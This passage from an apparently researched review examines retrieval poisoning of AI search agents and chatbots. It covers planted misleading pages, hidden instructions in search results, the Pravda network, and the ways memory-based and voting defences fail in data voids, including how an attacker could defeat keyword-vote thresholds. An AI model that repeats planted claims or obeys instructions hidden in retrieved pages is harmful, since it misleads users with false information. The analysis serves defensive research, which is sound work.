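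Eleven cases is a small sample, but the pattern is unlikely to be luck. The agent rejected four of the eleven claims. If the date of the flaw made no difference, those four would include all three well-documented cases only about 1 time in 41.

The choice of claims is a bigger concern. For the flaws after the cutoff, the researchers deliberately wrote claims about runtime behaviour that the published description of the flaw could not settle, so the results do not show how an agent would treat a false claim about a new flaw that was easier to check. They also assigned the levels partly from the results. Redis, for example, counts as knowledge-verifiable because the newer model rejected the claim. The Verification Boundary therefore describes these cases well but has not yet been shown to predict new ones. A stronger test would assign the levels before running the agent.

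The study also used only one agent design. In some tests, the researchers withheld correct write-ups to create an information monopoly, so those results apply to the period before anyone has published a reliable account.

### Where the two defences stop working

The first defence in *Poisoned Playbooks* is verification prompting, which instructs the agent to separate claims it can check from claims it cannot. It cut adoption from 100% to zero or near zero on five runtime-dependent challenges. The agents marked the false claims as unverified and based their plans on the source code instead.

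The prompt gave the agents no new evidence, so they had not discovered that the claims were false. They succeeded because they could solve the challenge without relying on those claims. If the question asks only about the disputed claim, as in "who won the election?", an agent has no such alternative. At best, it could report that it cannot confirm the result.

The second defence, multi-source retrieval, has the agent fetch and compare several documents. The researchers report that it substantially reduced adoption when correct documents were available, though they give no figures. It fails when the attacker has an information monopoly, because the extra documents add no reliable evidence. For a recent event, it could fail on the first day but work a week later if correct documents have appeared by then. The researchers also mention, but did not test, an attacker publishing several documents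 that agree with each other.

Restricting the agent to established sources would avoid many planted pages. That may be acceptable for a flaw from 2021, but it would make the agent much less useful for one discovered yesterday.

### Tests with pages dated today

In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a test of general search agents that includes a gap between the training cutoff and the date of the question. They used an AI model to create 300 cases. Each has a harmless question, an unsafe result that the agent should avoid, and guidelines for a misleading page that could cause that result.

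In every case, the threat arises after the tested models' training cutoff. A second AI model writes the misleading page as if it had appeared around the day of the test, because Dong and colleagues reasoned that a single outdated page among several current ones would be an unrealistic threat. The cases have no fixed date, so researchers can reuse them later with new pages.

The researchers added each page to the end of five genuine Google results. In the simplest setup, the model received the results for the user's question and wrote an answer. Across 17 models, an average of 63% of answers contained the unsafe result, with rates of 73% for misinformation and 55% for hidden instructions. The most resistant model had rates of 36% and 5%. One likely reason misinformation succeeded more often is that a model can recognise an out-of-place instruction without knowing the subject, but needs some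 relevant evidence to recognise a false fact.

The Gemini 2.5 models had later training cutoffs than many of the others but did not reliably do better. We would expect this if every threat was too recent for any of the models to know about.

Searching more lowered the rate. With GPT-4.1 mini, it was 90.5% in the simplest setup, 77.8% when the model could choose to run up to three searches, and 57.4% in a research system that planned several searches and reviewed the results. Much of this difference came from the number of searches the model ran. When it had to run three, six or nine, the rates were 50%, 44% and 37%. When it could stop early, the rate stayed at about 74% whatever the limit. The extra searches presumably found better pages, so they would help less in a data void.

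A reminder that some websites may be unreliable had little effect. Filtering the search results with another AI model roughly halved the attack's success rate, although the filter caught only 44% of the misleading pages. Unlike the reminder, verification prompting succeeded in *Poisoned Playbooks*, perhaps because the security agents had to sort claims by whether they could check them and had source code to work from.

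Users would have had little reason to notice a problem. An AI model rated how useful the answers seemed. When the models answering the questions could choose their own searches, their average score was 92.2 out of 100 with the misleading page and 91.4 without it.

These rates apply after a misleading page has reached the search results, and Dong and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often agents fail in everyday use. They kept only cases in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, produced the unsafe result with the misleading page but not without it. This removed cases that would probably have been harder to exploit. They also didn't run matched cases from before the cutoff, so they can't show how much the time gap contributed.

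### The president who did not die of rabies

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, links the answer to r/poisonai, a Reddit group that posts false information for AI models to pick up. One of the group's favourite stories was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies, and DuckDuckGo repeated a version in which Vance infected Trump before dying. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report.

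No model trained before June 2026 could have learned from its training data whether Trump was still alive that month. But as with the advice to eat rocks, the system had general knowledge that should have led it to treat the story as extremely unlikely. A post quoted in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* gave Vance's age at death as 205.

The web could have settled the matter. Dellinger's article appeared 18 days after Trump's supposed death, and the death of a sitting president would have been the main story on every news site long before then, so the absence of such reports was strong evidence that he was alive. A lack of coverage would be much weaker evidence against a claim about an obscure product such as Ulvexa.

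The reported search was "when did trump die of rabies", which presupposes that he died. Few reliable pages would match that phrase, because reporters had no reason to write that Trump had not died of rabies. The phrase was a data void even though Trump was one of the most heavily covered people in the world. A second search for recent news about him would probably have exposed the error, but a system that searches only for the user's words might never run one.

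The AI Incident Database records that DuckDuckGo said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", fixed the result and planned updates. Dellinger puts part of the blame on the AI for inventing connections between sources. Search Assist also cited an unrelated ABC News report, which supports Dellinger's view because no attacker had to plant that report.

### How well do chatbots handle the day's news?

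The rabies answer was striking, but one error can't establish how often chatbots get the news wrong. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions they wrote from same-day BBC News stories in six languages. All the models' training cutoffs came before the test.

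The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and three others scored above 90%. In a smaller test, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

Without web search, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Guessing among the five options would have given 20%, so the models could still work out many answers from general knowledge and the options.

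When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer. Over 70% of errors occurred because it either found nothing relevant enough or relied on a similar page with different facts.

Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. Chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a question about what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but one chatbot found 10% to 12% on an English industry website and answered 10%. An event can therefore be well covered in one language and still be close to a data void for a search system that rarely finds pages in that language. Suzgun and colleagues did not test whether this makes planted pages in Hindi more effective.

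The chatbots did much worse when the question contained a mistake. For four days, the researchers changed one detail in each English question, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. The four chatbots in this test had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions.

| Chatbot | Noticed the false detail | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
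| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | Not given in the summary | 19% |

Gemini detected more of the false details than Grok but gave fewer correct answers. Grok often found the correct facts without detecting the false detail in the question. The most vulnerable chatbot based its answer on the false detail 64% of the time.

People who have seen a planted story are likely to ask this kind of question because they already believe part of it. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because accurate BBC reports existed and the researchers had not published pages supporting the false details.

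### Before and after a correction

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested how chatbots' answers change when reliable coverage appears. From February 2026, it asked versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before it published an article correcting them, then asked again afterwards. In five months it listed 39 errors, 33 before the corrections were published and six after.

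Some corrections worked completely, while others worked only in part. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window changed its answer after the fact check appeared. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to reject AI-generated pictures of Earth from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models still got them wrong. In another case, Grok dropped a false quotation from New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

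Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from its list of errors. Many of the errors involved identifying pictures and videos, a different task from judging a written claim. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer connection instead of the normal ChatGPT app, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the original images.

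Google made a similar objection about outdated models and said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims when Google retested them. But Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks may already have been online, so the result does not show what Gemini's users would have seen in the first few hours.

### When chatbots stopped declining to answer

Chatbots used to cite their training cutoff and decline to answer questions about recent events. For *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. The chatbots gave no answer to 31% of prompts in August 2024 and 0% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

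The share of correct responses rose too. NewsGuard (2025) reports in a press release that 49% of responses in 2024 either repeated the claim or failed to debunk it, so 51% debunked it, compared with 65% in 2025. The 31-point fall in non-answers was therefore matched by a 17-point rise in false answers and a 14-point rise in correct ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to mislead a user than to tell them nothing.

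The 35% is not an estimate for ordinary users. Euronews (2025) reports that NewsGuard tested ten false claims using a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious prompt meant to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. With so few claims, results can also vary from one audit to the next. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found a rate of just over 28% with newer models and an eleventh chatbot, DeepSeek.

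NewsGuard attributes the rise in false answers to web search, which exposed chatbots to unreliable sites, including some that Russian disinformation operations had filled with false claims. It also describes chatbots encountering data voids where only malign actors had published anything. In the first hours after an event, declining to answer may be the most accurate response, but by August 2025 none of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested declined to answer.

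## Did the Pravda network train the chatbots or fill gaps in search?

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. It is the best-known Russian operation that fills the web with material chatbots might repeat. Researchers agree that chatbots have sometimes repeated these claims but disagree about why.

The dispute mixes up how the claims reached chatbots, through training or live search, with whether the network's operators filled gaps in coverage on purpose. A network can deliberately exploit data voids without altering any model. The term "LLM grooming" adds to the confusion because some researchers use it only for attempts to influence training, while others include search.

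### A network with few human readers

VIGINUM, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), VIGINUM found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers the network. The sites only copy Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, often with machine translation, so their claims usually exist elsewhere too.

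The term "LLM grooming" comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, counted 97 sites in the network, aimed at countries, languages, organisations such as NATO and leaders such as Emmanuel Macron. It picked ten sites at random and counted the articles each published in 48 hours, which ranged from three on the Guinea-Bissau site to 1,112 on the Serbian-language one. The project used the average to estimate that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year.

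This estimate is rough, since the Serbian site alone published more than half the articles in the sample. It may also be too low, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including one aimed at the United States that published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. NewsGuard later reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but the American Sunlight Project had counted articles from only a few days in January and February 2025. *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro Russia Pravda network*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, puts the network's total output at more than 5.8 million articles.

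Hardly anyone seemed to read the Pravda sites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each, and half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, and scrolling often failed. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the most likely audience was the programs that collect web pages for search engines and for AI training data.

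The project wrote only that the network "may have been" built to flood language models, and it presented this as one of three possible motives that could operate together. The other two were to saturate the web so that other sites would cite the network, and to make claims feel familiar, since people tend to believe what they have seen several times.

The American Sunlight Project's argument from timing is weak. The group dated the Pravda network to February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and treated the timing as a sign that models were the target. But NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, and a footnote in the group's own report also gives early 2022. The network's purpose could still have changed later.

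### What did NewsGuard test?

In March 2025, NewsGuard published an audit of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Claude. Its analysts chose 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread and asked about each using neutral, leading and "malign" prompts, the same three kinds as in the August 2025 audit. Of the 450 responses, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% gave no answer.

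One of the leading questions was why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform. He had not banned it, and the app had never been available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

NewsGuard counted a response as misinformation even if it came with a warning. It did not publish the full list of prompts, the scores of individual chatbots or separate rates for the three kinds of prompt. Readers therefore cannot calculate how often a neutral question led to a false answer, the figure that matters most for ordinary users.

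The 33.6% figure also does not measure how often Pravda supplied the claim. Of the 450 responses, about 151 repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to a Pravda article, and some of those 56 were debunking the claim. So at least 95 responses repeated a false claim without linking to the network. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which explains some of these cases. In others, the chatbot may have taken the claim from the sites that Pravda copies.

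The links that did appear are good evidence that the chatbots were searching the web. One chatbot attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump to a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit. A model is very unlikely to have learned such a recent article in training. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, but in the same report it described LLM grooming as a way of saturating training data. Its evidence supports only the claim about retrieved data.

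### The case for data voids

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested whether grooming or missing coverage better explained the citations. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They used four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 responses.

Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Another three covered broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The last five closely followed specific Pravda stories, with details the researchers considered too obscure for anyone to have publicly debunked.

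Only 21 responses (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and just four did both. Of the other 30 that cited Pravda, ten described conflicting reports, ten called the claim unverified, nine connected it with disinformation outlets or campaigns, and one identified Pravda as a source of disinformation.

All 34 citations came from five questions:

| Claim in the question | Origin of the question | Chatbot that cited Pravda | Responses citing Pravda, out of 8 |
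|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian fighters burned an effigy of Trump | NewsGuard | Grok-2 | 6 |
| A Ukrainian defence official stole $46 million | NewsGuard | Copilot | 8 |
| US laboratories are developing biological weapons in Armenia | Pravda story | Copilot | 8 |
| NATO has facilities and officers in Odesa | Pravda story | Copilot | 8 |
| The Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia | Pravda story | Copilot | 4 |

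Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if grooming had worked, the chatbots would have cited Pravda in response to all kinds of questions. None of the answers to the broad questions cited it, so the researchers concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda because they could find little else.

The researchers' best evidence is a pair of questions that differ by one word. No chatbot cited Pravda when asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, but Copilot cited it every time when asked the same about Armenia. The Ukrainian claim is a famous falsehood with plenty of reliable coverage, while the Armenian one is obscure. Even a very specific question about CIA laboratories in Ukraine produced no Pravda citations, which suggests that coverage of the subject mattered more than how detailed the question was.

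### How strong is the inference?

The sample is effectively smaller than 416 responses, because all 34 citations came from five combinations of a question and a chatbot. Only three of the 13 questions were broad, and if citations had fallen on five questions at random, they would have missed all three broad ones about one time in five. The researchers' regression found a statistically significant effect, but it counted repeated answers to the same question as separate observations.

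They also did not measure how much reliable coverage each question had. Five of the ten narrower questions produced no Pravda citations. For two of the other five, NewsGuard had publicly called the claims false in its March report, so at least one reliable page existed. The wording could also explain part of the result, because questions modelled on Pravda stories share their vocabulary. Guerra and colleagues' planted pages appeared more often when a question contained more of the page's words.

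A bigger problem is that citations are a poor test of training, because a model could repeat a claim it learned in training without linking to a source. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 responses that supported a false claim, yet it never cited Pravda. The chatbots could answer with or without searching, so Gemini may have drawn on its training data, used other websites or made a mistake. Training on Pravda material might also have its strongest effect on obscure subjects, where little other text contradicts it. In that case, chatbots would do worse on narrow questions whether the cause was training or gaps in search.

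Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test alternatives such as hallucination, in which a model makes up an answer. They consider hallucination unlikely because they saw no invented web addresses and because several chatbots supported the same false claims. That agreement does not rule out training, since different models learn from many of the same pages. The researchers call their results preliminary, though in their subtitle they attribute the references to "information gaps, not manipulation".

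### Why do the audits give such different numbers?

ISD published a third study, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), in October 2025. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on five subjects related to the war: NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes. Each subject had a neutral question, a biased one and a "malicious" one that demanded support for a fixed opinion. Asking these questions in five languages produced 300 responses from the four chatbots.

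| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Maristany de las Casas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Responses | 450 | 416 | 300 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, asked in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions | Five broad subjects, asked in three ways |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 33.6% | 5% | Not measured |
| Cited Pravda | 12% of responses | 8% of responses | Two links in total |

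Alyukov and colleagues found a rate of Pravda citations fairly similar to NewsGuard's, but the two disagree on how often chatbots endorsed false claims, partly because they scored responses differently. Alyukov and colleagues did not count a response that called a claim unverified, whereas NewsGuard would have counted one that repeated a claim with that kind of caveat. But counting all 20 Pravda-citing responses that reported a conflict or an unverified claim would have raised Alyukov and colleagues' rate only from 5% to 10%.

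The questions probably explain much of the remaining difference between the results. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, while NewsGuard also asked why he had banned it. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the false claim or tried to elicit it. The tests also used different chatbots and took place several weeks apart, so developers may have responded to the publicity in between.

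In the ISD study, 18% of responses cited sources that Maristany de las Casas attributed to the Russian state, including state media and sites linked to Russian intelligence. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. Such a citation doesn't make an answer false, since a chatbot may cite state media to report what a government claims.

Pravda's near-absence fits the data void explanation, because broad questions about peace talks or refugees bring up many other sources. However, the study did not include Copilot, which had produced 28 of the 34 Pravda citations in the April test and might have cited Pravda more often in response to the same questions.

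Copying can also hide where a claim came from. ChatGPT cited an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT in response to Italian, Spanish and German prompts, but the link led to a copy on an Azerbaijani website, so a count of links to RT or Pravda would miss the citation. Maristany de las Casas concluded that outsiders lack the data to assess whether LLM grooming is happening on a large scale.

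### Has Pravda material entered training data?

The best evidence on training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The lab looked for the network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site. A year later it held about 40,000.

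The models that NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues tested in spring 2025 therefore probably learned little from English-language Pravda pages through Common Crawl. But companies can also collect pages with their own crawlers, and a model could have learned the same claims from the Russian outlets that Pravda copies.

Later models may have had more exposure. Each Common Crawl release contains roughly two billion items, so 40,000 pages are a tiny share, but they might be most of what exists on an obscure claim. DFRLab could not test whether a model had memorised them. It needed a large model with publicly available weights and without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. The one it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, has a training cutoff of December 2023, before the network published most of its material.

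DFRLab demonstrated such a test on older propaganda. It gave the model the opening sentence of a January 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the same method recovered nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

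Propaganda can therefore enter a model's memory, but appearing in an archive does not guarantee that it will. Developers remove duplicates and filter out low-quality pages before training, so a network that publishes the same article on dozens of sites may lose much of its volume. Reciting an article from its first sentence is also different from presenting its claims as true when a user asks a question.

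Pravda's claims can also reach chatbots indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab and the research company CheckFirst found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages (*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, DFRLab, 2025). Nearly four-fifths of the links were on Russian and Ukrainian pages. An editor who cites a Pravda article may repeat its claim on the Wikipedia page, where both search systems and developers collecting training data can find it. The link alone does not copy the article into Wikipedia.

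### Did anyone fill the gaps on purpose?

NewsGuard accepts that data voids matter. Its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, blames them in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) makes the company's fuller argument that propagandists deliberately fill the voids. McKenzie Sadeghi, NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, notes that chatbots do well on heavily reported events such as the massacre in Bucha and worse where reliable coverage is thin.

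Her clearest example is Jepp Hansen, a fictitious Danish F-16 pilot. After Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media claimed that Hansen had died there while training Ukrainian forces. Before that, the name had been associated online only with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States. Denmark's military denied having an F-16 instructor by that name, but several chatbots repeated the story.

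Someone evidently invented the pilot, so this data void was filled deliberately, but it is less clear whether the inventor had chatbots in mind. Inventing any person creates a data void, and a story about a dead NATO instructor would have been useful propaganda even without AI.

Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda targets voids, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They argue that a network aiming at voids would concentrate on obscure topics. This would be persuasive if each article took a lot of work to produce, but software can copy and translate thousands a day, so an operator can fill some voids by covering everything. The same behaviour would also fit an operator who only wants to report large numbers to a sponsor. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

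Some Russian propagandists have discussed influencing AI. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Moscow, telling a conference there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by spreading Russian narratives. His remark is evidence of his own ambitions, but NewsGuard does not show that he runs the Pravda network.

Leaked documents provide stronger evidence about another operator. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA summarises a June 2026 Bloomberg investigation into 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents describe plans for websites that would attract search traffic and influence chatbots. One project, for Germany, would have had about 200,000 pages. Another involved Wikipedia-style sites about Armenian politics. The company built at least three of these before their hosting provider blocked them.

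The practice extends beyond Russia. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes an Israeli-funded website that posed as an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days as part of an effort to make chatbots favour pro-Israel arguments. These cases make it more plausible that Pravda targeted chatbots deliberately, but no comparable documents from TigerWeb have appeared.

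### What have later tests found?

Tests from 2026 give better evidence about how chatbots answer questions in data voids, though they do not settle whether the network's content entered the training data. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses news sites for disinformation risk, asked chatbots about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted but mainstream media hardly covered. According to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%.

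Those figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. In one answer, Mistral answered yes when asked whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye. Claude quoted Russia's defence ministry but added that it had found reports only from Russian state media and no independent confirmation.

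GDI then blocked 191 sites from Claude's search results, which reduced the number of matched answers with those sites in their results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers agreeing with the claims was similar, at 10 without the block and 13 with it, and the sample was too small to show a difference. Sadeghi reports a similar pattern from May 2025, when some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but repeated the same claims from other Russian sites. This supports NewsGuard's argument that the claims matter more than the particular network, and makes it harder to attribute any one answer to Pravda.

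The British think tank Demos studied claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA reports that about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported the claims, while another 31% used them without mentioning their origin and 52% rebutted them. In *AI Manipulation*, Carl Miller, one of the researchers, classes this as retrieval poisoning, not training-data poisoning. Flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* accepts the one-in-six result but objects that it does not show Russia built the websites to influence AI. The objection is fair, since a model can repeat propaganda written for people.

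NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported a more reassuring result. NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and NPR judged that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". The results may differ partly because NewsGuard had already fact-checked these claims, whereas GDI deliberately chose subjects with little coverage.

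### What evidence would separate the explanations?

To detect an effect of training, researchers would have to turn web search off and ask about Pravda claims that predate the model's training cutoff. They would also need to ask about similar claims that nobody has published, because a model can agree with a falsehood by guessing. A higher rate of agreement with the published claims would suggest that the model had learned them.

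This would still not identify Pravda as the source, since RT or a Telegram channel may have published the same claim. Translation errors could help identify it. Pravda sites often write "BRIKS" for BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, because their translation software carries over the Russian spelling. A model that reproduced Pravda's distinctive mistakes along with its claims would be more likely to have learned from Pravda's copy. A more direct test would be to train two small models on the same data, adding Pravda pages for only one.

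To test the search explanation, AI companies could use their logs to show which pages a chatbot retrieved before it answered. Outside researchers could count the reliable pages on each subject before asking a chatbot about it, then repeat the question after a newspaper or fact-checker had published a correction. If the model and search system stayed the same and Pravda citations fell when reliable coverage appeared, the data void explanation would be much stronger.

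None of these tests would reveal what the operators wanted. Establishing their intent would require internal documents like those from the Social Design Agency, or a publishing record showing that the network chose subjects because others had written little about them.

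## Why do defences based on memory or agreement fail here?

A defence against retrieval poisoning needs something to compare a retrieved page with. Published defences use the model's memory, the other retrieved pages, or the usual features of genuine text. On a no-prior question in a data void, the model has no relevant memory and the other pages contain little or no reliable information.

### Comparing the page with what the model remembers

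Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, developed a method in which the model writes down what it knows before it judges the retrieved pages. It has three steps:

1. The model writes a passage from memory that bears on the question. If it has no reliable information, it can write nothing.
2. The model reads this passage alongside the retrieved ones, with a label showing which came from memory. It groups passages that agree, separates those that conflict and discards irrelevant ones.
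3. The model proposes an answer for each group and chooses the most reliable, considering where the passages came from and how many support each answer.

In one example, a model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The passage it wrote from memory wrongly named Zachary Levi, and one retrieved page seemed to agree, but four other pages named Jason Lee. This good coverage corrected the model's error, and it answered Lee, giving him 95% confidence and Levi 25%.

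On a no-prior question, the model may write no passages in the first step. Even on ordinary questions, when Wang and colleagues allowed at most one passage, the model wrote 0.69 on average, so it wrote none for about 31% of them. When the model writes none, the second step has only retrieved pages to group. In a void, the planted page forms the only relevant group, so the model chooses it.

The model may also guess. If the guess contradicts the planted page, the method has to choose between two made-up answers. If the guess matches, the method treats it as confirmation from a second source. A match is quite likely for a yes-or-no question, such as whether Ulvexa is safe for a child.

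Wang and colleagues also ran a worst-case test in which none of the retrieved pages helped. Ordinary RAG scored more than 50 points below the same model with no documents, while Astute RAG came close to the model's unaided score. Matching that score is useful only when the model already knows the answer, which it doesn't on a no-prior question.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a similar memory check with a filter for suspicious groups of pages. The model writes a note from memory about the question in fewer than 50 words, or "I don't know" if it is unsure. It then compares this note with the pages that passed the filter and decides which to trust. To measure the note's effect, the researchers removed it and repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on Llama 3.1 8B, with one planted page per question. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

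| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73% | 81% | 70% |
| TrustRAG without the memory note | 34% | 32% | 35% |
| Full TrustRAG | 9% | 18% | 11% |

Without the note, the attack succeeded about two to four times as often. A real no-prior question in a data void would probably be even harder to defend, because in this test the other retrieved pages were genuine and the model could still use its knowledge to judge them, even without writing a note.

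The instruction to write "I don't know" helps only if the model can detect that it lacks the answer. Llama 3's confident errors in ClashEval suggest that a model may guess instead. Even if it does write "I don't know", that does not contradict the planted page. TrustRAG warns the model in its last prompt that the pages may be untrustworthy but still asks for the best possible answer, and in a void the planted page supplies the only candidate. A cautious model might still decline to answer, but the published tests do not show how often it would.

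*TRIS* includes a memory check in which the model answers the question unaided, summarises each page's claim and judges whether the claim is compatible with its answer. The check removes a page only if it strongly contradicts the model's answer and shows no sign of being a legitimate update. An explicit rule keeps the page if the model is unsure.

This rule makes sense for everyday use, because a filter that removed every page the model could not judge would remove most of the news. But it lets through any planted page on a no-prior question. Attackers can also exploit the exception for updates, because false updates usually fooled GPT-5.5 in tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues.

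### Letting the pages vote

Another approach relies on agreement between pages instead of memory. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that has the model answer from each page separately, so a planted page can corrupt only its own answer. If a page contains nothing relevant, the model answers "I don't know" and the system ignores that page. The system then combines the remaining answers into one.

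Suppose the defence takes a simple vote among five retrieved pages. Let g be the number of genuine pages that give the correct answer and a the number of planted pages that give the attacker's answer. The other pages do not address the question, so they are not counted. The attacker wins if a is greater than g.

| Genuine pages that answer (g) | Planted pages needed to win | Planted pages needed if every answer must have two supporting pages |
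|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |

With three genuine answers, the attacker would need four planted pages, but only two of the five places are left. The attacker would have to push a genuine page off the list, for example by taking three places and leaving two genuine answers. In a data void there are no genuine answers (g = 0), so one planted page is enough to win the vote.

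RobustRAG's standard method counts keywords instead of whole answers, so that "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" can support each other. It keeps a keyword if it appears in at least μ of the separate answers, where

μ = min(0.2 × n, 3)

and n is the number of pages that produced an answer. The model then writes the final answer from the surviving keywords, without seeing the pages again.

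If all ten pages produce an answer, μ is 2, and a keyword that appears only in the planted page's answer does not survive. If only the planted page produces an answer, μ is 0.2 and all its keywords survive. A keyword that appears in only one page's answer survives whenever five or fewer pages produce an answer.

The threshold falls with n because a fixed threshold of 3 would discard every keyword on a question that only one or two pages address, even if those pages were honest. The system cannot tell an honest page on an obscure subject from a planted one by counting.

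Xiang and colleagues consider the problem solvable only when useful genuine pages outnumber planted ones, and they do not try to protect other questions. Multi-source retrieval fails under an information monopoly in *Poisoned Playbooks* for the same reason.

If a system requires two pages to agree, an attacker has to publish two pages instead of one. That is little extra work for anyone with an article-writing program like the one that promoted the Apollo-9 wristband. The rule would also make the system withhold some correct answers, such as the name of a small company's founder when only the company's own website gives it.

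A defence could instead count each page that doesn't answer the question as a vote for "I don't know". Four such pages would then outvote one planted page, but they would also outvote the only genuine page about a village of 35 people.

*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes ReliabilityRAG, a related system that looks for contradictions between pairs of pages and keeps the largest set in which it finds none. A planted page in a data void contradicts no other page, so the system keeps it.

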